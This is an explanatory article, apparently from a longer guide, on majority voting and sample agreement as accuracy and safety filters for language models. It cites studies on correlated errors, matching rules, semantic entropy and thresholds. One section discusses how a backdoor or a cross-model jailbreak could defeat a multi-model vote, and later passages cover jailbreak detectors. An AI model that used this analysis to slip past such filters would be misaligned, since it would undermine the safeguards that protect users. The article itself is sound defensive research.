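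Shared mistakes can make a large vote less accurate than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or reliable sources, rather than consensus, will improve accuracy.

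That seems slightly too harsh. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average of 0.746, even though it gave models that scored below 0.6 the same weight as Gemini. A developer who didn't know which model was best at a new task would have gained from voting. The vote also had to answer every question, whereas an agreement filter can abstain.

### A jury of four models

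Liu got better results with a smaller, stronger panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted each problem once without seeing the others' work, and the panel returned the most common final answer. On AIME 2024, the panel solved 21 of the 30 problems with four answers per problem. A vote over 32 answers from one model solved 13.

When Liu kept the number of answers and the average accuracy the same, a panel of distinct models still beat one resampled model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, so the panel's advantage did not come only from including stronger models. Liu also measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means no tendency to fail together and 1 means always failing together. It was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Using different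 families therefore reduces the correlation, but most of it remains.

The advantage was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the panel voted to choose among 12 answers from one model, accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 33.3% for a vote among the answers themselves. With 198 questions, that difference could be due to chance. Liu also acknowledges that a panel may not beat its strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability.

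No vote can detect an error if every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate of such errors the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it from four quantities. These are the number of models M, their average accuracy a, the correlation between their errors ρ, and the probability s that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer rather than some other one. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

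Floor = s^M × Π_{j=0}^{M−1} [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j).

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all give the same tempting answer. Take four models that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.16% of questions. If ρ is 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73 × 0.8, or about 7%, which is 44 times the rate for independent errors. The floor then rises with how tempting the common mistake is, from 0.4% if s is 0.5 to 4.6% if s is 0.9.

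In Liu's tests, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions, and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Unanimity is therefore much better evidence that an answer is right in some subjects than in others. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from habits the models had in common, such as reporting a quantity in the default textbook unit.

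Across seven benchmarks, the formula's predictions were off by about one percentage point on average, which can be a large error for a safety filter. On OlympiadBench, another set of maths problems, the formula predicted a floor of 2.2%, but the actual rate was 4.0%. The panel's accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro was also well below what developers usually report for these models, so the measured floors may not apply to other set-ups.

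A developer building a safety filter similarly needs to know how often all the models give the same harmful answer to the same prompt. All five of Churilov's models invented some of the same package names, which suggests that this rate is not zero. Agreement can't reveal these cases, so the developer has to find them another way, such as through expert labels or a registry lookup.

### How many votes a panel is worth

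Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of correlation, because people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. If n models have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is r, the panel's average error varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. This is the panel's effective number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine judges from seven model families on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two votes.

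| Models | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of r = 0.44, even a thousand models count as fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

Kohli's panel was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench items, but the best single judge was right on 95.5%. In a separate test of whether one sentence follows from another, the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, this would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors may not be clear mistakes, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and those people often disagreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them in that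 test from 0.39 to 0.46.

Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among recent leading models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better RewardBench response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of only 0.07 in pairs of one leading model and one smaller open-weight model. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%.

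But the three leading models reached 93.3% on their own. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, the order reversed, with the mixed panel scoring 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%, a gap of only ten pairs. A weaker model may therefore be worth including if it fails on different items from the stronger ones, but developers have to test this on their own task.

Voting can help even when the effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another prompt for a model already on the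 panel.

The effective number also doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and can rise as that accuracy falls. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that one group of judges shared. They reversed the correct labels on some pairs so that the response the group favoured counted as wrong. The correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though more of the majority decisions were wrong.

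For a pair of models, it is more useful to measure directly how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both will accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

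If both models have a 20% error rate and their correlation r is 0.36, the pair accepts 9.8% of false claims. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues reported measurements that fit this pattern. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing two accurate models may therefore matter more than choosing two from different families.

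### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Models make benchmark errors by accident, but an attacker can choose which models fail. When someone is attacking them, the benefit of comparing models depends on whether the attacker has to do extra work to make each model fail.

A backdoor makes a model produce harmful output when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A model without the backdoor isn't built to respond to that trigger, so its samples won't support the harmful output. Kalai and colleagues propose a method that requires at least s of k models to be safe. To defeat it, an attacker must plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of them. With five models and s = 3, that means tampering with at least three.

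This protection depends on the models having separate origins. Two products built on the same open-weight model may inherit the same backdoor, and so may two models trained on the same poisoned data. Models with a shared origin can be very similar. In an example from Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which have the same underlying language model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who wants this protection should therefore check where each model's weights and training data came from, as well as which company sells it.

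Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help less against jailbreaks that work on many models until models become safer individually, because an attacker needs no extra work to target each one. Suppose a filter takes a majority vote among five models, each of which complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least three will comply in about 0.9% of cases. If a jailbreak raises each model's compliance rate to 80%, at least three will comply in 94% of cases. The attacker can also keep testing new prompts until one gets past most of the models.

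A filter that compares text might still block the jailbreak if the harmful answers differ, but it would also block many long, harmless answers. If the jailbreak relies on a string of characters that stops working when slightly changed, sending altered copies of the prompt to one model may help more than adding a sixth model. Neither is likely to help much against a fluent jailbreak that works on most models.

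## Deciding what counts as the same answer

A program needs a matching rule to decide which of its samples agree. Ten samples can all match under one rule and all differ under another. The compute figures below assume ten samples, which form 45 pairs.

| Matching rule | Two answers match if | Cost for ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character is the same | Almost nothing |
| Normalised text | They are identical after a clean-up | Almost nothing, but each task needs its own clean-up rules |
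| Shared words or edit distance | They have enough words in common, or few edits turn one into the other | 45 comparisons, without a model |
| Embeddings | A model turns them into similar lists of numbers | 10 runs of a small model |
| Two-way entailment | Each answer implies the other | 18 to 90 runs of a model |
| A model as selector | No fixed rule: a model reads all the answers and picks the most typical | 1 run of a large model on a long prompt |

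### Why long answers never match word for word

Two independent samples both come out as a particular text y with probability P(y)². Adding this up over every possible text gives the chance that the two samples are identical:

Σ_y P(y)².

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the model chooses each one from two equally likely options, which is one bit of randomness per token. There are then 2^200 possible answers, each with probability 2^−200. The chance that two samples match exactly is the sum of the squared probabilities, 2^200 × 2^−400 = 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. A match is still extremely unlikely with 45 pairs instead of one.

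Real text is usually more predictable than this. If one token has a probability of 0.9 at each step and a single alternative has 0.1, two samples that have matched so far get the same next token 82% of the time. About 14% of pairs are still identical after ten tokens, but only about 6 in 10^18 are still identical after 200.

The formula squares each text's probability, which makes small probabilities negligible, so nearly all matches between long texts come from those the model is unusually likely to produce, such as a stock refusal or a memorised passage. Suppose a model reproduces a copyrighted passage in 10% of samples and otherwise writes long, varied answers. A filter that requires two identical copies among ten samples will return the passage for 26% of queries and abstain on the rest. Kalai and colleagues compare output probabilities instead, so their method does not need two samples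 to match.

### Shared words and small edits

Normalising the text removes trivial differences before the comparison. A program might convert everything to lower case, delete punctuation, write numbers as digits and keep only the final answer. This is often enough for arithmetic problems, but careless normalising can destroy information. If a program deletes punctuation and then leading zeros, "0.5 mg" becomes "5 mg".

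Other rules give partial credit for similar wording. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Neither gives extra weight to the words that matter most. "Start with 5 mg once a day" and "Start with 50 mg once a day" share six of eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.75, and their edit distance is one character. "Five milligrams daily" gives the same dose as the first answer but shares no words with it, so their Jaccard similarity is zero.

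Word counts can also reflect style instead of content. Luo and Gowda trained a simple word-based classifier to recognise successful jailbreaks. None of the 50 features it weighted most heavily as signs of a jailbreak named a harm, and about a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". The classifier flagged a refusal as a jailbreak when the refusal went on to list sources of help. A matching rule based on shared phrases could likewise group a refusal like this with answers that give the harmful instructions.

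### Harm that changes its wording

Rules that compare wording can miss a harm that recurs in different words. Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom, and 12 of 20 samples recommend adding vinegar to bleach, which releases chlorine gas. One sample suggests "a splash of vinegar in the bleach", another "equal parts of each", and no two use the same wording. A developer who looks for repeated text wrongly concludes that a vote will remove the harm, even though 60% of the samples give the same dangerous advice.

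The mistake can stay hidden because a verbatim filter never delivers the dangerous advice or the safe answers, since the wording of both varies. When the developer switches to meaning-level matching to reduce abstentions, the dangerous answers start to match one another, as the safe ones do. If each sample has a 60% chance of being harmful and all the harmful samples match, six or more of ten samples will contain the dangerous advice in 63% of queries.

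The switch removes the accidental protection that varied wording gave, so a developer should measure repetition again whenever the matching rule changes.

### Similar subject, different advice

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a model computes from a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them and count the texts as the same if the cosine exceeds a threshold, such as 0.85. This method recognizes paraphrases much better than comparing shared words does, but it can also count two texts as the same when they give opposite advice on the same subject.

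In *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025), Sleem, Francois and colleagues tested whether embeddings could separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They made small random changes to 161 harmful prompts, collected ten responses to each version, and measured the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings. The scores for successful and failed attacks overlapped too much to tell them apart. One likely reason is that embeddings can represent negation poorly, so "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" may have almost the same embedding.

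The amount of agreement also depends on which rule a developer picks. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of questions when grouped by word overlap, and for 79% when grouped by embedding similarity. In another comparison, two embedding models with the same threshold of 0.85 put all ten answers in one group for 78% and 92% of questions. An agreement rate therefore means little without the rule and threshold used to measure it.

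Small differences are especially hard to judge in computer code, because changing one line can make a safe program dangerous while leaving the text almost identical. One alternative is to compare what programs do, so that two programs can agree even if they look completely different. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* describes a method that runs every sampled program on the same inputs, groups the programs that produce the same outputs, and selects one from the largest group.

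Grouping programs by their outputs separates safe programs from harmful ones only if the test inputs expose the difference. For example, two programs might look up a customer by surname. One passes the surname to the database safely, while the other pastes it straight into the database command, which lets an attacker enter their own command. Both return the same record for "Smith", so they fall into the same group unless a test input contains an attack. Developers can generate extra test inputs, but these reveal a flaw only if one of them triggers it.

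### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar and colleagues test this in both directions by showing a language model the question and both answers, then asking whether the first answer entails the second, and then whether the second entails the first. The model needs the question because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France.

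The program sorts answers into groups by comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If the answer matches one, it joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. Sorting ten answers takes nine comparisons (18 checks) if they all match, and 45 comparisons (up to 90 checks) if they all differ.

Checking entailment in both directions keeps an answer that adds something dangerous out of a group of safe ones. "Scrub with bleach, then add vinegar" entails "scrub with bleach", but the reverse is not true, so the two go in separate groups. This check is too strict for long answers. Nearly every essay makes some point that the others leave out, so ten good essays can form ten groups.

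For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into separate factual claims and test each one. In an experiment on 21 short biographies by GPT-4, a model extracted 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, the model then wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times.

They also used a looser rule for these comparisons, under which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That suits short facts, but it would be risky in a safety filter. The answer that adds vinegar would now match the plain bleach answer, because it entails the plain answer and the two don't contradict each other. A vague answer can cause a worse error. "Take it once a day" matches both "take 5 mg once a day" and "take 50 mg once a day", so if the vague answer is the first member of a group, both doses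 can join.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use these groups to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers are spread across different meanings. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, then

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c).

The simplest version estimates P(c) as the share of samples in the group. If all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, a split of six to four gives 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A filter can withhold the answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit. Another version weights each sample by its token probabilities, but the two perform about equally well, so the method also works when only the model's text is available.

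Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of trivia, science, general knowledge and maths questions. They scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687. Refusing the questions with the highest semantic entropy also made the remaining answers more accurate. This is good evidence that comparing meanings can remove many arbitrary errors.

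Entropy doesn't measure which group of answers is right. Six safe answers and four dangerous ones get the same score, 0.67, as four safe answers and six dangerous ones, and ten identical dangerous answers get zero, the lowest possible uncertainty. Ten versions of "I don't know" would also score zero, so in the biography experiment the researchers had to add a rule that set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear".

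Training that makes models more helpful and polite may make zero entropy more common. Mingyi Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after this kind of training, and the share of TruthfulQA questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions whether the answer is right or wrong. Across 200 questions, semantic entropy scored only 0.51, and a larger entailment model did not help.

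TruthfulQA is close to a worst case, since popular misconceptions are the errors that a model repeats. The effect also varied greatly between models, with single-group rates of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. Uniform samples make safe answers easier for an agreement filter to match, which reduces abstentions, but they also make the remaining errors harder to remove.

### Picking the most typical answer

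Some methods skip the grouping and return the sample that most resembles the others. Minimum Bayes risk selection, which researchers developed mainly for machine translation, scores each of n samples by its average similarity to the rest:

score(y_i) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ_{j≠i} u(y_i, y_j).

Here u is any measure of similarity between two texts, and the method selects the sample with the highest score. If u is 1 for answers that match exactly and 0 otherwise, a sample's score is the share of other samples that give the same answer. Selecting the highest score is then an ordinary vote, which is why *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) treats self-consistency as a special case of the method.

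A graded measure of similarity can select a compromise that few samples support. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a support assistant told to reply to a customer with either repair steps or a warranty email, but not both. Five of six candidates followed the instruction. Similarity scoring selected the sixth, which mixed the two formats and so partly resembled all the others.

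In a safety filter, the compromise could be a response that apologises and then complies. Suppose ten samples consist of six refusals, three sets of harmful instructions, and one apology followed by the instructions. Two samples of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, a refusal and a set of instructions have a similarity of 0.2, and the mixed response has a similarity of 0.6 to every other sample. Each refusal scores (5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 9 = 0.58. The mixed response scores 0.60 and wins, even though six of the ten samples were refusals.

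Eikema and colleagues often found this problem in 3,000 sets of answers that they built to mix different formats, emotions or conversational purposes. The winner was the most typical answer of its kind in only 36% of cases with one standard similarity measure and 48% with another. They propose several fixes, including grouping the answers first and counting low similarities as zero. In the example above, counting similarities below 0.7 as zero gives each refusal a score of 0.44 and the mixed response a score of 0.

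A language model can also measure how similar two answers are. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) reports that this produced better answers than word overlap or embeddings on two tests of general helpfulness, but required many extra model runs. Neither of these studies measured whether the method removes harmful answers.

Universal self-consistency leaves the whole choice to a model, so it can handle answers that have no exact match. When several samples each listed a different set of names, the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the other lists. With eight samples, the method scored 90.2% on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers by Google's PaLM 2-L from 62.1% to 67.7%. Shuffling the samples made little difference, but accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number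 of samples rose to 16, perhaps because models count imperfectly in long prompts.

For safety, the main weakness of this method is that it doesn't show how many samples agree. The model selects an answer even if the samples have nothing in common, so a filter needs a separate test to decide when to abstain. The model may also give little reasoning for its choice. In an example from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compared maths answers step by step but chose between programs without doing so. In the original experiments, asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one improved the summaries, but a filter that favoured detail could select the most usable set of harmful instructions.

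### Ten answers, three winners

Suppose a user asks for the starting dose of a medicine. The safe dose is 5 mg a day and 50 mg is dangerous. The program draws ten samples:

| Answer | Copies |
|---|---|
| Please ask your pharmacist. | 3 |
| Start with 5 mg once a day. | 1 |
| Five milligrams daily. | 1 |
| The starting dose is 5 mg per day. | 1 |
| Begin on 5 mg daily. | 1 |
| Start with 50 mg once a day. | 1 |
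| Take 50 mg once a day. | 1 |
| Start on 50 mg once a day. | 1 |

A verbatim vote selects "Please ask your pharmacist", the only answer with more than one copy. This is safe but doesn't answer the question.

Minimum Bayes risk selection with Jaccard similarity picks "Start with 50 mg once a day". Its average similarity to the other nine answers is 0.26, compared with 0.24 for the highest-scoring 5 mg answer and 0.22 for the pharmacist answer. The dangerous answers happen to share more of their wording, and "Start with 5 mg once a day" adds to their score because it differs from the selected answer by only one word.

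Two-way entailment groups the four 5 mg answers together. This is the largest group, ahead of three answers for 50 mg and three that refer the user to the pharmacist, so the filter selects an answer from it. The voting threshold determines whether four out of ten is enough to pass.

The safe result is fragile. If the model that checks entailment classifies "once a day" as more specific than "daily", the first 5 mg answer is no longer counted with its group and the vote becomes a three-way tie. If one of the 5 mg samples had said 50 mg, the dangerous group would have won four to three.

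### Disagreement as a warning sign

Another approach uses disagreement between samples only to flag possible jailbreaks. The idea is that a jailbreak sets a model's safety training against its tendency to follow instructions, so repeated samples should include both refusals and compliant answers.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of this idea that AI agents largely designed and carried out. The agents used an embedding-based version of semantic entropy to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, with models from the Llama and Qwen families. The method missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts and was very sensitive to its settings. The agents attributed 73% to 97% of the misses to the models refusing in nearly the same words every time.

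That failure is serious for a detector of harmful prompts but less so for a filter of outputs. If a model refuses a harmful request ten times in a row, the filter should pass the refusal. The more worrying misses are jailbreaks that succeed every time, because ten compliant answers can be as consistent as ten refusals.

To make the alarm more reliable, Sleem and colleagues measured similarity with NegBLEURT, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning and is sensitive to negation. For each set of ten responses, they calculated each response's average similarity to the other nine and kept the highest average, which is the score of the response that minimum Bayes risk selection would choose. A low value means that even the most typical response is unlike the rest. This score separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones much better than cosine similarity did, but the two groups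 still overlapped, especially when the changes to the prompt were large.

Their finished detector, NegBLEURT Forest, mostly stops comparing samples with each other. It extracts a key sentence from a response, compares it with about 50 typical refusals, and flags the response if it stands out from them. On the original prompts, it caught every successful jailbreak of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but about one in five of the responses it flagged were false positives. On Gemma, a detector in the style of SmoothLLM was more accurate, at 98.8% compared with 90.1%. When the researchers scrambled part of each prompt, the SmoothLLM-style detector's accuracy fell to 60.3%, while NegBLEURT Forest's fell only to 87.6%.

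These results come from harmful requests, which a model should refuse. The detector would probably also flag many helpful answers to ordinary questions, because a correct pancake recipe is unlike a refusal too. Luo and Gowda tested a simplified version on both harmful and harmless material. It caught more jailbreaks than their word-based classifier but raised so many false alarms that they called inconsistency "sensitive but not selective". Harmless answers also vary, and when a model rarely complies with harmful requests, this ordinary variation accounts for most of the disagreement.

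## Setting the vote and the number of samples

After the matching rule sorts the samples into groups, the filter applies a voting rule to decide whether any group is large enough to pass. The developer chooses how many samples to draw, n, and how many must agree, t.

### Voting rules and ties

| Rule | An answer passes if | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | It has more votes than any other answer | Possible, so the filter needs a tie rule |
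| Majority | More than half of the samples support it | Impossible, but an even split leaves no winner |
| Threshold of t out of n | At least t samples support it | Possible only if t is no more than half of n |
| Unanimity | All n samples support it | Impossible |

In the earlier example about a starting dose, four samples gave 5 mg, three gave 50 mg and three referred the user to a pharmacist. A plurality vote or a threshold of four out of ten passes the 5 mg answer, while a majority or unanimity rule makes the filter abstain.

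Experiments on accuracy usually break ties with a fixed rule so that every question gets an answer. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the model's token probabilities. Wind and colleagues took the alphabetically first option, even when three models gave three different answers. The alphabetical rule would be bad for a safety filter that votes on the labels "comply" and "refuse", because every tie would result in compliance. Refusing or abstaining on a tie is safer.

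Ties become rarer with more samples but don't disappear. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with 50 samples per vote, 7.5% of votes on AIME maths problems and 0.8% on GPQA science questions had a tie for first place.

### The chance that a majority is harmful

Suppose each sample on a prompt is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k of the n samples are harmful, and each has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). If n is odd, a harmful majority needs at least (n + 1)/2 harmful samples, so the delivered harm rate is

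q = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

For five samples, this is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. At p = 0.1, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.009.

| Harm rate p | 3 samples | 5 samples | 11 samples | 21 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
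| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 82.6% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Voting reduces harm on prompts where p is below one half and increases it where p is above one half. More samples strengthen both effects, but slowly when p is close to one half. At p = 40%, bringing the delivered harm rate below 1% takes about 130 samples.

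These figures are exact for a vote between two labels, safe and harmful. For a majority vote on text, they are an upper limit, which the filter reaches only if all the harmful samples match one another.

An even number of samples helps only if the filter abstains on ties. With six samples and random tie-breaking, the delivered harm rate is the same as with five. If the filter abstains on ties, the rate at p = 30% falls from 16.3% to 7.0%, but the filter gives no answer to 18.5% of queries.

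The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. This is reasonable for repeated samples from one model on one prompt, since each is a separate draw from the same distribution. It is wrong for a panel of different models, because their errors are correlated. The ten judges in the main panel that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent votes.

### When the safe answers split the vote

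A plurality vote can select a harmful answer even when p is below one half. Suppose 40% of samples give the same harmful answer, while the safe samples split into three groups of 20% each because the matching rule counts them as different answers. With five samples and random tie-breaking, a plurality vote returns the harmful answer on 51% of queries, compared with 40% for a single sample. This figure approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, because the harmful answer is the most common one.

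With five samples, a majority rule returns the harmful answer on 32% of queries. As the number of samples grows, this rate approaches zero, but the filter ends up abstaining almost every time.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) models two kinds of error. With probability η, a sample gives one of many scattered wrong answers. Otherwise, it gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability δ and the right answer with probability 1 − δ. As the number of samples grows, a plurality vote becomes almost always right if δ is below one half and almost always wrong if δ is above it. Scattered errors only affect how many samples this takes. For a safety filter, the result similarly depends on whether the model produces answers in the largest safe group more often than answers in the largest harmful one.

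Yang and colleagues measured how often a plurality winner has little support. They drew five samples per maths problem from two very small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. The winning answer had at most two of the five votes on 72% of problems for one model and 47% for the other. Across all their tests, voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. In 80% to 90% of those cases, the winner had no more than two votes, so a majority rule would have abstained.

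### Why the average harm rate is not enough

The overall effect of voting depends on how harmful outputs are spread across prompts. In every row of this table, a single sample is harmful 10% of the time on average.

| How the harm is spread | Delivered harm with one sample | With a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt is harmful 10% of the time | 10% | 0.9% |
| Half of prompts are harmful 20% of the time | 10% | 2.9% |
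| One prompt in five is harmful half the time | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt in eight is harmful 80% of the time | 10% | 11.8% |
| One prompt in ten is always harmful | 10% | 10% |

The same vote removes more than 90% of the harm in the top row and none of it in the bottom row. Real traffic is probably a mixture of these two cases, as it was in Larsen's refusal data.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, shows that voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, each answered 198 GPQA questions at least 64 times. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because accuracy on a few questions improved by as much as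 66 to 70 percentage points, while most of the others lost less.

These models usually got the questions wrong, so a filter on easier material would do better. Bahuguna estimated the results of smaller votes by repeatedly drawing subsets from the stored answers, a method that is useful for any filter. A developer who has already collected 20 labeled samples per prompt can use it to estimate the effect of a five-sample vote on each prompt without running the model again.

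### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising t makes the filter return harmful outputs less often but abstain more often. The next table assumes ten samples, a harm rate of 30%, and a matching rule that puts all safe samples in one group and all harmful samples in another.

| Votes needed out of ten | Harmful answer delivered | Safe answer delivered | Filter abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
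| 7 | 1.1% | 65.0% | 34.0% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 38.3% | 61.6% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 97.2% |

Requiring eight votes instead of six cuts the delivered harm by a factor of 30, but it also withholds more than half of the safe answers that would have passed with six.

If p is 70% instead, the harmful and safe columns swap. With a threshold of eight, the filter delivers a harmful answer on 38.3% of queries and a safe one on 0.16%. A stricter threshold still reduces the total harm on such a prompt, but nearly every answer that gets through is harmful.

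Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured this trade-off with AI agents that searched for information in several steps to answer 200 questions. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the four models:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
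|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For GPT-5, requiring all five samples to agree raised accuracy to 90.2% but reduced the share of questions answered to 48%. Mehta attributes the limit on accuracy to questions on which an agent repeatedly makes the same early mistake. The benefit varies greatly between models. Gemini's accuracy improved by about one point, but it left over a third of questions unanswered.

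Requiring unanimity can greatly reduce the number of answers accepted without making them more accurate. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that uses four votes to read drawings of chemical structures. With two votes required, it accepted 81.7% of images and was right on 88.8% of those. Requiring three votes raised accuracy to 98.5% and lowered acceptance to 52.1%. Requiring all four cut acceptance to 22.4% without improving accuracy. Similarly, when Liu's four-model jury was given the 30 problems of AIME 2024, all 15 answers with at least three votes were right. Requiring unanimity rejected five of them.

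### How many samples to draw

A few samples give only a rough idea of how common an answer is. If an answer's true share of the model's output is 37%, three samples will all give it about 5% of the time. The chance is also about 5% for five samples at a share of 55%, ten at 74% and 20 at 86%. So five matching answers are fairly good evidence that the answer is the model's most common one, but poor evidence that the model gives it nearly every time.

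Mehta gives a general bound that also covers votes that are not unanimous. With probability at least 1 − ε, the observed share of k samples lies within

√(ln(2/ε) / (2k))

of the true share. For 95% confidence, the margin is 78 percentage points with three samples, 43 with ten and 30 with 20. This is a cautious bound, and the typical error is smaller, but it shows why a threshold of "90% agreement" means little with ten samples.

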